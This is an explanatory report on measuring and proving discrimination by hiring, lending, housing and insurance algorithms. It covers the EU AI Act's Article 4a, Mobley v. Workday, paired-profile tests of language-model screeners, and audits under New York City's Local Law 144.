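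A trusted third party can link an organisation's decisions to answers that people have already given elsewhere. For example, a national statistics office that holds ethnicity data might match it to an employer's list of decisions and return only the totals, so the employer never learns anyone's ethnicity. The results can be as good as recorded data if the matching works, but matching may fail more often for some groups, such as women who have changed their surname.

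Encrypted computation can produce the totals without giving any one organisation the whole data set. In a simple version, each applicant's device splits their answer (1 for Black, 0 otherwise) into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. The device might split a 1 into 738 and −737, and send the first to the employer and the second to an auditor. Neither number reveals the answer on its own. To count the Black applicants whom the employer selected, each side adds up its numbers for the selected applicants, and the two sides combine their totals. The count is exact, but the parties must decide in advance what to calculate, and a total for a group of one or two people can still reveal someone's race.

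### Looking for badly treated groups without labels

Clustering can use a system's outcomes to find groups that it treats unusually badly, without data on protected characteristics. An open-source tool from the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit does this by repeatedly dividing people into clusters with similar records and comparing how the system treats them. In a hiring system, it might find that applicants with foreign diplomas and short employment histories rarely get interviews.

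A person then has to work out who is in the cluster and whether the law protects them. If most are recent immigrants, the employer may have found indirect discrimination by ethnicity, but if most are new graduates, it may have found an age disparity or nothing unlawful. Clustering can miss discrimination against a group whose members are spread across many clusters. Some clusters will look bad by chance, so the analyst should check the worst one on held-out data.

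| Route | Legal question it can help answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary survey | Does a practice disadvantage a group, including disabled people or a religious minority? | People who don't answer may differ from those who do |
| Estimation from surname and address | Is there enough sign of a racial disparity to investigate, or, if the whole range points one way, to begin a claim? | Errors vary with wealth and area |
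| Linkage by a third party | Does a disparity remain among people who applied for the same job or have similar credit records? | Needs legal permission and accurate matching |
| Encrypted computation | Is an agreed figure, such as the impact ratio, low enough to matter? | Each further question needs a new calculation |
| Clustering | Which rule or type of applicant deserves a closer look? | Doesn't measure a disparity between protected groups |

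Estimation from names is a poor way to establish anything about one individual. A claimant can state her own race, but her lawyers may need estimates for the thousands of other applicants they compare her with. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S (2024)* also mentions the criticism that BISG's broad categories can hide groups with distinct disadvantages. A claim by Vietnamese applicants would need better data than an estimate for all Asian and Pacific Islander applicants together.

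### Article 4a of the AI Act

The EU has tried to make direct measurement easier. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special category data to detect and correct bias. An employer that bought a recruitment system could not rely on Article 10(5), even if the bias came from how the employer used the system. In July 2026 the EU replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which covers far more organisations.

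Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows that providers of high-risk systems keep their permission and that deployers of those systems now have one too, as do providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For these newly included organisations, the bias must be of a kind that Article 10 already covers, such as unlawful discrimination. Article 4a does not require them to look for such bias.

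The processing must be "strictly necessary" in every case, and the organisation must:

- establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- limit reuse of the data and apply state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes);
- control and document access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality see the data;
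- keep the data from other parties;
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
- record why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Article 4a relies on the GDPR's exception for matters of substantial public interest. An organisation using it must still meet the GDPR's other requirements, such as having a lawful basis for the processing. The article does not permit the organisation to treat people differently, for example by setting separate cut-offs.

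An outside auditor who receives applicants' ethnicity probably counts as another party under the rule against sharing, so it is safer for the auditor to write the calculation and for the company to run it under supervision. Linkage by a statistics office would probably also need a legal basis other than Article 4a.

### Is the wider permission justified?

The case for Article 4a is that an organisation can't correct a disparity it isn't allowed to measure. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) treats bias detection as a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. Its example is software that scores applications for public permits or licences. Such software may fall outside the high-risk list but can still shut some groups out of public services. Under the preamble, providers should also be able to use the permission while they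 prepare for the postponed high-risk duties.

The European Data Protection Board, made up of national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, broadly accepted this reasoning when they commented on the draft in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They agreed that undetected bias may harm more people than the processing puts at risk, and that no list of high-risk systems can be complete. But they warned of abuse and objected mainly that the draft had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

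The final text restored the stricter wording. It also addressed points in the opinion by limiting the kinds of bias that qualify, adding the permit example and making clear that the wider permission creates no duty. The authorities had also wanted organisations with lower-risk systems to use the data only when the likely harm was serious enough to justify it. Article 4a has no separate test of seriousness, so when these organisations can use the data will depend largely on how strictly regulators interpret necessity.

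European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, opposed the agreed text with eight other organisations, including Amnesty International. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that the exception will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It adds that pseudonymisation offers weak protection because AI tools can now re-identify people from detailed records. It also argues that regulators will struggle to notice misuse in systems that escape most of the AI Act's requirements.

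The objection about re-identification is serious because a useful bias test has to link ethnicity to detailed records of work or credit. Deletion and access controls reduce the danger only if companies apply them. The GDPR partly answers the objection about oversight, since data protection authorities enforce it whatever a system's risk category. But they still have to learn that the processing is happening, and the required record of reasons stays with the company unless an authority asks for it. On balance, the permission seems justified for a deployer that tests decisions about jobs or loans, where the alternative is often to guess ethnicity from names and addresses. It is harder to justify for a low-stakes system whose provider merely might find bias.

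Some answers will still be missing under Article 4a, because applicants can decline to give their ethnicity. A company must also delete the data, so it may be unable to repeat its test if someone brings a claim two years later. Before deletion, its software should check that no group total is small enough to identify anyone, then save the totals, the number of people who did not answer and the exact calculation.

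## What can a regulator or auditor find out without full access to the system?

Even an investigator who knows every applicant's race and sex may never see the model used to assess them. Chien and colleagues examined this problem in 15 US enforcement actions. To find these cases, they searched legal databases in May 2025, reviewed 88 results, and dropped those in which the algorithm was incidental or nobody alleged discrimination against a protected group. They also searched the web for settlements and complaints to regulators, which are often missing from the databases.

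The areas covered by the actions include hiring, housing, insurance, credit, parole and shop security. At least six actions ended in settlements, and the study lists none that ended with a court finding of discrimination. The cases are therefore better evidence of what investigators struggled to obtain than of what would persuade a judge. The sample is also unrepresentative, because confidential investigations and many state cases leave no searchable record.

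Chien and colleagues identified five gaps between fairness research and the needs of investigators. Researchers lack efficient ways to find equally accurate but less discriminatory models, to trace bias through a series of scores, and to measure disparate impact in a way that would hold up in court. They also tend to assume complete data, whereas investigators often have only partial records and no data on race. When Allstate settled a case about insurance premiums in 2007, it had no data on its policyholders' race, so nobody could notify the people who might have had a claim.

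### Four levels of access

| Access | What an investigator can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs, such as adverts or published loan data | A gap large enough to justify an investigation | Applicants' full qualifications, and which practice caused the gap |
| Queries with invented cases | Whether changing one detail changes the result | How real applicants fared |
| Decision logs | Selection rates, and the effect of cut-offs and human overrides | Why the model gave a particular score |
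| The model and its training data | Which inputs and labels matter, and whether a less discriminatory model exists | People's motives, and who never applied |

An investigator doesn't always need full access to the system. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Rite Aid's face recognition system, which looked for suspected shoplifters, produced more than 900 alerts in five days for a single image. An investigator can tell from the log alone that most of those alerts must have been wrong. To show that false alerts fell more often on Black or Asian customers, the investigator would also need information about customers' race. The case ended in a settlement that bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years.

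### Records of the original decisions

Suppose an employer's software recommends 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for interview. Recruiters then interview 10 men it didn't recommend and reject 8 women it did recommend. The final selection rates are 50% for men and 32% for women, an impact ratio of 0.64. An investigator who has only the final list may blame the software, but the log of recommendations and overrides shows that the gap arose from the recruiters' overrides.

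The log must also record the model version and cut-off used for each decision. A vendor may update its model several times a year, and an employer may raise the cut-off for a popular job, so running last year's applications through today's system may not reproduce last year's decisions. The applicants' data must be kept as they were when each decision was made. If a credit bureau has since corrected a woman's file, the same model may now approve her, and the lender's refusal will look like a person's mistake rather than the model's decision.

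Chien and colleagues call for research on rebuilding old model versions from fragments of code and deployment logs, which suggests that investigators cannot rely on companies to keep the old versions. They also illustrate how a finding can depend on which records the company supplied.

Missing records can also count against the company. Under the Uniform Guidelines, US agencies may infer adverse impact if an employer failed to keep the required data and a group is underrepresented among its workers in that type of job. In *Danfoss* (1989), the European Court of Justice held that once women showed they earned less than men on average, an employer with a completely opaque pay system had to prove it did not discriminate. In *Meister*, the Court said that a rejected applicant has no right to see the employer's file, but a refusal to disclose anything can count as evidence of discrimination.

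### When one score feeds another

Many decisions rely on a score that another company calculated for a different purpose. Any disparity in that score can carry over into later decisions. Chien and colleagues call this cascading bias.

In 2022 rental applicants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent Solutions, which scores prospective tenants for landlords. They alleged that its score used credit history, although Black and Hispanic applicants and people with housing vouchers are more likely to have low credit scores. They also argued that credit history is a poor guide to a voucher holder's reliability, because the voucher guarantees the landlord a monthly payment. If a voucher covers $1,100 of a $1,500 rent, the tenant pays only $400. In 2024 SafeRent settled for $2.28 million and agreed to change its screening, particularly for voucher holders.

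An invented example shows why such disparities are hard to trace. Suppose 20 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants have poor credit scores. A landlord's tool rejects half of the applicants with poor scores and a tenth of the rest, regardless of race. The landlord also requires tenants to buy insurance, and the insurer refuses half of the remaining applicants with poor scores.

| Stage | White applicants left | Black applicants left | Ratio |
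|---|---|---|---|
| After the landlord's tool | 82 of 100 | 74 of 100 | 0.90 |
| After the insurer | 77 of 100 | 64 of 100 | 0.83 |

The landlord and the insurer can both truthfully report that they treat people with the same credit score alike. A regression that controls for the score would show no gap at either stage, even though the final ratio is 0.83. To trace the disparity, an investigator needs both the score each company received and the decision it made. The investigator can then ask, as the SafeRent plaintiffs did, whether each company had a good reason to use the score.

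### Vendor and employer in *Mobley v. Workday*

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US case on whether a software vendor can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time.

Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that the case could proceed, but she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She did accept that it could be the employers' agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains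 that an agent may be directly liable if employers have delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates.

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim against Workday (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Judge Lin reasoned that the applicants all raise the same question, whether Workday's recommendations disadvantage older people, even if employers give those recommendations different weight.

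In June 2026, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* let claims under California law proceed, although many of the plaintiffs live and applied for jobs elsewhere. She rejected Workday's argument that it can't be liable under that law if the employer isn't, as Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains. A month later, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that only existing employees can bring such claims, so this part of the case may not survive a later appeal.

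The plaintiffs asked the court in September 2026 to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked the court to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

Much of the argument is now about records. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

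That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail at every employer. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). Roughly nine in ten applications therefore led to no offer, with or without AI. A better test would compare the gap between older and younger applicants at the 112 employers with the gap at the others. It would be better still to compare the same employers before and after they switched a feature on. Both tests need applicants' ages and a dated record of each employer's settings.

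Workday maintains that its customers make the hiring decisions. If so, the customers hold some of the essential evidence, such as which recommendations recruiters ignored, while Workday holds the model. A regulator who asks only one of them will probably get only part of the evidence. Employers have their own reason to secure access in their contracts with vendors, because they can be liable even if the vendor is too.

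### Paired-profile tests

A regulator or auditor can run a paired-profile test without anything from the company's files. The tester submits two profiles that differ only in a signal of a protected characteristic, often the name, and compares the responses.

Fair housing groups developed paired testing with real people. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a Black tester alleged that an agent told her no flats were available but told a white tester that some were. The US Supreme Court held that she could sue even though she had never intended to rent one. In 2000 a federal appeals court allowed testers to sue over job applications under Title VII. In the best-known hiring study to use the method, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent almost 5,000 fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with white-sounding names drew about 50% more calls than those with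 Black-sounding names.

Testing a website may mean creating false profiles, which its terms of use usually forbid. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers who planned to do this on job sites would not commit a crime under the main US computer hacking law.

The arithmetic depends on the pairs that got different answers. Suppose a tester submits 200 pairs. The employer's software advances both profiles in 60 pairs and neither in 90. In 35 pairs it advances only the profile with a white-sounding name, and in 15 only the one with a Black-sounding name. A standard test (McNemar's) ignores the other 150 pairs:

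z = (35 − 15) ÷ √(35 + 15) = 2.8

If the name made no difference, a gap this large would arise about once in 200 times.

### Language models that screen applicants

A language model may give the same CV a score of 71 the first time and 74 the second, so the tester has to submit each profile several times to learn how much the scores vary by chance.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, wrote 24 job applications, 12 loan applications and 12 medical cases with no demographic details. They tested each one with six names in turn, each suggesting a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Four models made 7,909 separate decisions: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much smaller model. Only Haiku and Llama judged the loans and medical cases. The prompts varied; for example, some asked the model to reason first or to imagine a panel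 discussion.

Their most useful result for auditors is a correction to their own earlier draft. They had taken the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores and divided it by the difference between two runs on the same profile. The answer was about 2.4, which they read as a substantial disparity. But six random numbers naturally spread further apart than two. If chance variation follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

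expected spread of six scores ÷ expected gap between two = 2.53σ ÷ 1.13σ = 2.25

Nearly all of the apparent disparity was noise. An auditor who compares many groups should therefore measure how much disparity chance alone produces across the same number of groups.

Using the corrected method, Morla and colleagues tested 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. They found a consistent difference between groups in four, all in hiring. Names suggesting white men scored lowest in all four, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups ranged from 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one combination, Sonnet advanced 50% of the applications with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names. The ratio of these two rates, 0.77, was the only impact ratio below four-fifths among the 34 combinations.

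The effects are small and the test used only five names per group, so it can't separate a reaction to the group from a reaction to a particular name. Names also suggest social class. Although the title refers to agents, each decision was a single reply to a prompt, so the results are weak evidence about a system that searches for information or passes work between several models.

Morla and colleagues cite two studies. In one, An and colleagues found systematic disparities in about 361,000 CVs with randomised identities, but the direction of the disparities varied. In the other, Karvonen and Marks found that telling a model to avoid bias worked in simple tests but stopped working once the prompt included realistic detail. An auditor should therefore test the employer's actual prompt, job description and model version, because a vendor's general result for the same model may not apply.

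Submitting many profiles is cheap but can exceed a vendor's usage limits. Hartmann and colleagues, also cited in *AgentFairBench*, matched the accuracy of ordinary stratified sampling with up to 40 times fewer queries.

### Different treatment and real applicants

A paired test submits two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, to show whether the name changed the result. It is good evidence of direct discrimination in EU and UK law, which don't require a bad motive. In the US it helps to prove disparate treatment, but the claimant must also connect the result to someone's intent. The intentional discrimination claims against Workday failed early.

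The test is much less useful for disparate impact. In the warehouse example, the experience requirement excluded half the women and 30% of the men. But two paired CVs list the same experience, so both meet the requirement or both fail it, and the test shows no difference between men and women.

An impact ratio from a paired test also depends on which profiles the tester wrote. If every invented applicant is outstanding, the software may advance them all, giving a ratio of 1. If they are all borderline, a small bias can change many decisions. Morla and colleagues therefore describe their 0.77 as a screening statistic rather than a finding of adverse impact. To estimate the effect on real applicants, an auditor needs the employer's decision logs.

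Details other than a name can also signal an applicant's race or health. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that software could infer his race from it. A test that changes only the name would leave Morehouse on both CVs. The tester could substitute another college, but the employer might argue that the applicants were no longer equally qualified. Another plaintiff alleges that hiring software can detect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. A tester can add a gap to one CV in each pair and see whether the score falls, but the employer may try to justify the lower score.

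### Data that companies must report

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires US lenders to report data on their mortgage applications, including applicants' race and sex, and much of this is public. Borrowers who sued Navy Federal Credit Union for race discrimination in 2023 cited research by the federal credit union regulator, which had used the 2020 and 2021 data to study disparities in credit unions' mortgage lending. The data were enough to support an allegation before the borrowers had seen any of the lender's files. But the public data omit credit scores, so a lender can reply that differences in credit scores explain a disparity, and borrowers need the lender's records to answer.

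US employers don't have to publish anything similar about job applicants. The nearest equivalent is the EEO-1 report, which companies with at least 100 employees have had to send to the EEOC every year since 1966. Each report gives the number of workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten job categories, and together the reports typically cover more than 50 million employees. The EEOC is not allowed to publish an individual company's report, but it has used the reports to choose and guide investigations.

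On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement, with 30 days for public comment. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that the reports cost employers hundreds of millions of dollars and may encourage them to discriminate to diversify, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). Former Democratic officials of the agency called the claim about discrimination unsupported speculation. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the proposal, cited a California supermarket chain whose reports showed a workforce that was nearly 100% Hispanic. The EEOC is investigating whether the chain refused to recruit or hire non-Hispanic people.

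Ending the reports would make such patterns harder to notice, but would have less effect on a case about hiring software, because the reports count employees rather than applicants and don't include which tools an employer used. A company whose workforce reflects the local population could still have software that rejects capable older people, since the reports don't include age. Employers' separate duty under the Uniform Guidelines to keep applicant records matters more for such a case.

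Article 77 of the EU's AI Act originally let public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, request documentation on a high-risk system directly from the company. Since the July 2026 amendments, they have to go through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. EDRi and its partners argue that this will delay access and weaken independent oversight, especially of systems used by the police and migration authorities. The amendments don't affect any powers these bodies have under other laws.

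The objection about delay is reasonable, because a claimant may have only a few months to bring a case. But a small equality body may welcome a technically expert regulator that can obtain the documents and explain them. In 2027 the larger obstacle will probably be that many of the documents don't exist, because the postponed high-risk duties start only that December and generally won't cover private companies' older systems. Without them, an equality body will have to rely on its powers under national law, complainants' own records and paired-profile tests.

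## What happened when rules prescribed the calculation?

Companies that choose their own fairness metric can pick one that makes them look good, and outsiders struggle to compare the results. A prescribed formula should solve both problems. Regulators have tried or proposed formulas for hiring software, housing adverts and insurance, but they differ widely on who does the calculation and what happens after a bad result.

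| Rule | What it measures | Who calculates | Who sees the results | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 (hiring, 2023) | Impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined | An independent auditor hired for the job | Anyone who finds the summary on the employer's website | Nothing under the law itself |
| Meta's settlement (housing adverts, 2022) | The difference between the people who could see an advert and those who did | Meta, with an outside reviewer | The public, through the reviewer's reports | A breach of the settlement |
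| Colorado's draft test (life insurance, 2023) | Gaps in approvals and premiums by estimated race | The insurer | The state regulator | Further tests, then correction |
| New York State's circular letter (insurance, 2024) | Statistics the insurer picks from a suggested list | The insurer | The state regulator, if it asks | A search for a justification and an alternative |

### The arithmetic of Local Law 144

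Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, and that weighs heavily in the decision. Employers may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For a tool that selects people, it is the ordinary impact ratio, with the most selected category as the benchmark. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor works out a scoring rate, which is the share of a category that scores above the median for the whole sample:

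impact ratio = scoring rate for a category ÷ scoring rate for the highest-scoring category

The median is convenient because the auditor doesn't need to know any employer's cut-off, but it can make a tool look fairer than it is in use. In the earlier example, men average 680 and women 660, with a standard deviation of 80. If the groups are the same size, about 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. An employer that interviewed only people scoring above 840 would have a ratio of 0.54.

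Auditors must calculate the ratio for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for all 14 combinations of the two, which makes 23 ratios in a full audit. The audit does not cover age or disability. Auditors may omit the ratio for a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must still give its size and its selection or scoring rate, and explain the omission. People of unknown sex or race appear only as a count. The rules set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

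The city's worked examples show how much small groups can affect the results. In one, a tool screens 2,571 applicants, and the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. Seven of the 17 women advanced, and one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor could also have omitted the ratio, because these women are under 1% of the applicants. In the other example, a tool scores 168 people for "culture fit". Four of them are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, who make up 2.4% of the data, too large a share to leave out. Three scored above the median, which ties the group for the highest scoring rate. If the fourth had too, the group would have become the benchmark, and every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter.

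Comparing every group with the most successful one also makes chance look like bias. Suppose there are 14 groups of 50 applicants, and every applicant has a 50% chance of selection. Luck alone will typically spread the groups' selection rates from about 38% to 62%, so the lowest impact ratio will be about 0.6. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts on the law. One made the related complaint that analysts traditionally choose the group they are concerned about before looking at the data, whereas under the city's formula the comparison depends on the data.

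### Why did so few employers publish an audit?

An employer can avoid the law by giving the tool less weight. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, weights it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases 60% of its decision on a score and 40% on an interview needs an audit, but one that weights them equally does not. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. Several people told Groves and colleagues that software vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition.

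For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in autumn 2023, as a job seeker might. They spent up to half an hour on each employer and found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show what share of employers broke the law. An employer without an audit might not use such a tool, might use one but consider it exempt, or might be breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The sample was largely employers that hire Cornell graduates,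 so it may not reflect hiring for shop or warehouse jobs.

Some employers also had a reason not to publish a completed audit, because a ratio below 0.8 could attract a federal investigation or a lawsuit. The city's maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for one that continues, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 in two categories, although the employer may have stopped using the tool.

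The published audits were mostly reassuring, with only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected falling below 0.8. Some auditors, however, thought that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall below that threshold. Selective publication would explain the difference, though the auditors were giving their impressions and had no measurements of the whole market.

### What do the published audits contain?

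*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits in 44 reports, all that the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than from comparing men with women overall.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. Nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) fell below 0.8. If each of the 23 ratios in a full audit independently had a 2.3% chance of doing so, about 42% of audits would contain at least one. A vendor can therefore describe a set of audits as almost entirely clean while its critics describe the same set as mostly flawed. A headline figure means little without the group sizes.

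Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the others. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If x applicants are unknown, and all of them might belong to one group, that group's selection rate must satisfy:

selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

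The city's first worked example includes 250 applicants whose group is unknown. The tool selected 170 of the 390 applicants known to be Black, and their published impact ratio is 0.84. If all the unknown applicants were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27% to 66%. Their impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27 if the white selection rate stayed the same. If the unknown applicants in each real audit also all belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

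Applicants who decline to answer may also differ from those who answer, and the law bars auditors from estimating the missing data. According to Groves and colleagues, some auditors still guess race and sex from names. One client with no data on sex assumed that its applicants were half men and half women because the US population is.

The rule leaves several other choices open. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that an auditor may leave out periods of historical data as long as the summary discloses the omission. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be easy to pick rows that gave "stellar results", though the auditor's own firm would not. Employers may also rely on pooled data from several companies, provided they contribute their own records or have never used the tool. A reader often can't tell how much of an audit concerns the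 employer that posted it.

The rule lets auditors use test data when there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, a term it doesn't define. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one, a random number generator had supplied the applicants' scores, and in another, every group had the same selection rate, so applicants can't learn anything about the tool from either result.

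The formula also caused confusion. Dividing by the highest rate can't produce a ratio above 1, but 54% of the audits contained one, generally because the auditor had left the most successful group out of the comparison. Even the city's own example contains an error. One table lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, while the table that splits them by sex lists 395 applicants and 172 selections. The 13 extra applicants in the first table can't account for its 32 extra selections. With the second table's figures, the ratio for Hispanic applicants would be 0.84 instead of 0.97.

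### Who checks the audits?

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's staff rang the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

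The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving, for example, the auditor's independence, the data and the method. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so they had all published something. The review did not cover employers that had published no audit.

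The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. That is a weak basis for confidence when most test complaints went astray. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and one in part, and promised better training, closer reviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to look for violations beyond those that people complain about, to study why complaints are so rare, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Wright and colleagues had understood that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it does. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

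Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to work at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm expects more aggressive enforcement in general. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, which could lead to amendments but does not itself change the audit.

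A federal change could cause a more immediate problem. The city's rule takes its racial and sex categories from the EEO-1 report, the annual workforce report that the EEOC proposed to abolish in July 2026. If the EEOC abolishes the report, the rule will refer to a form that nobody has to file, so the city would be wise to write the categories into the rule itself.

### Meta's housing adverts

The Justice Department's settlement with Meta, the owner of Facebook, went further than Local Law 144 by prescribing a result as well as a measurement. The government alleged in June 2022 that Meta's advertising system broke the Fair Housing Act, partly because its algorithms relied on protected characteristics to determine which users saw housing adverts. According to the Justice Department's case page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty under the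 Act, and stopped offering housing advertisers a tool for finding "lookalike" audiences. It also agreed not to let them target adverts by protected characteristics, and to build what it called a variance reduction system.

The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices, and the actual audience is the people who see the advert. Variance is the difference between the two audiences' shares of each sex or estimated racial group. If women make up half of the eligible audience but account for 62% of the views, the variance for sex is 12 percentage points. While an advert runs, the system compares the two audiences and adjusts the advert's bids for further views to reduce the variance.

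In January 2023 the parties agreed numerical targets that would take effect in stages. At one stage, the variance for sex had to be no more than 10% in 91.7% of the adverts covered, and the variance for estimated race or ethnicity had to be no more than 10% in 81.0% of them. The target for race is lower because there are more groups and Meta has to estimate who belongs to them. Meta used BISG, the method based on surnames and addresses, and assigned a user to a group if the probability was above 50%, so the measured variance may be too high or too low.

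An outside firm, Guidehouse, reviewed the results. It recalculated the variance for each housing advert in the first reporting period and used synthetic data to check how sensitive the measure was to the BISG threshold. In a later report, Guidehouse checked how Meta sampled the eligible audience and counted views, and verified that Meta had met the targets. The Justice Department's case page lists five of these reports, the last of them updated in December 2024. Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the settlement's targets, but the Fair Housing Act still applies.

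This is better evidence of change than anything from New York City, because Meta altered the system and somebody else checked the figures. Meta also could not decide for itself whether the rule applied, since the new system had to cover all housing adverts on its platforms. However, the measure takes the eligible audience as given. If an advertiser's choices produce an eligible audience that is 90% white, an actual audience that is 90% white has no variance. The limits on targeting reduce this problem, but the formula can't detect it. A low variance also doesn't show that more Black families found homes.

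The arrangement would be hard to copy elsewhere because it required a federal investigation, months of negotiation over the targets and a company able to rebuild its advertising system. The settlement probably also gave Meta some legal protection, which an employer acting alone would not have, for adjusting its results towards a numerical target.

### Insurance in Colorado and New York

Colorado passed a law in 2021 that bars insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit histories, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other characteristics. The ban also covers algorithms and models that use such data. The first rule under this law took effect in November 2023 and requires life insurers to have governance and risk management for these models. The rule does not require independent audits, as Groves and colleagues note.

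In September 2023 the state's insurance division also published a draft rule with a numerical test for life insurers. An insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then use regression to compare approval rates and premiums while controlling for a short list of factors, such as age and tobacco use. If it found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in the premium per $1,000 of cover, it would have to test individual variables to find the cause.

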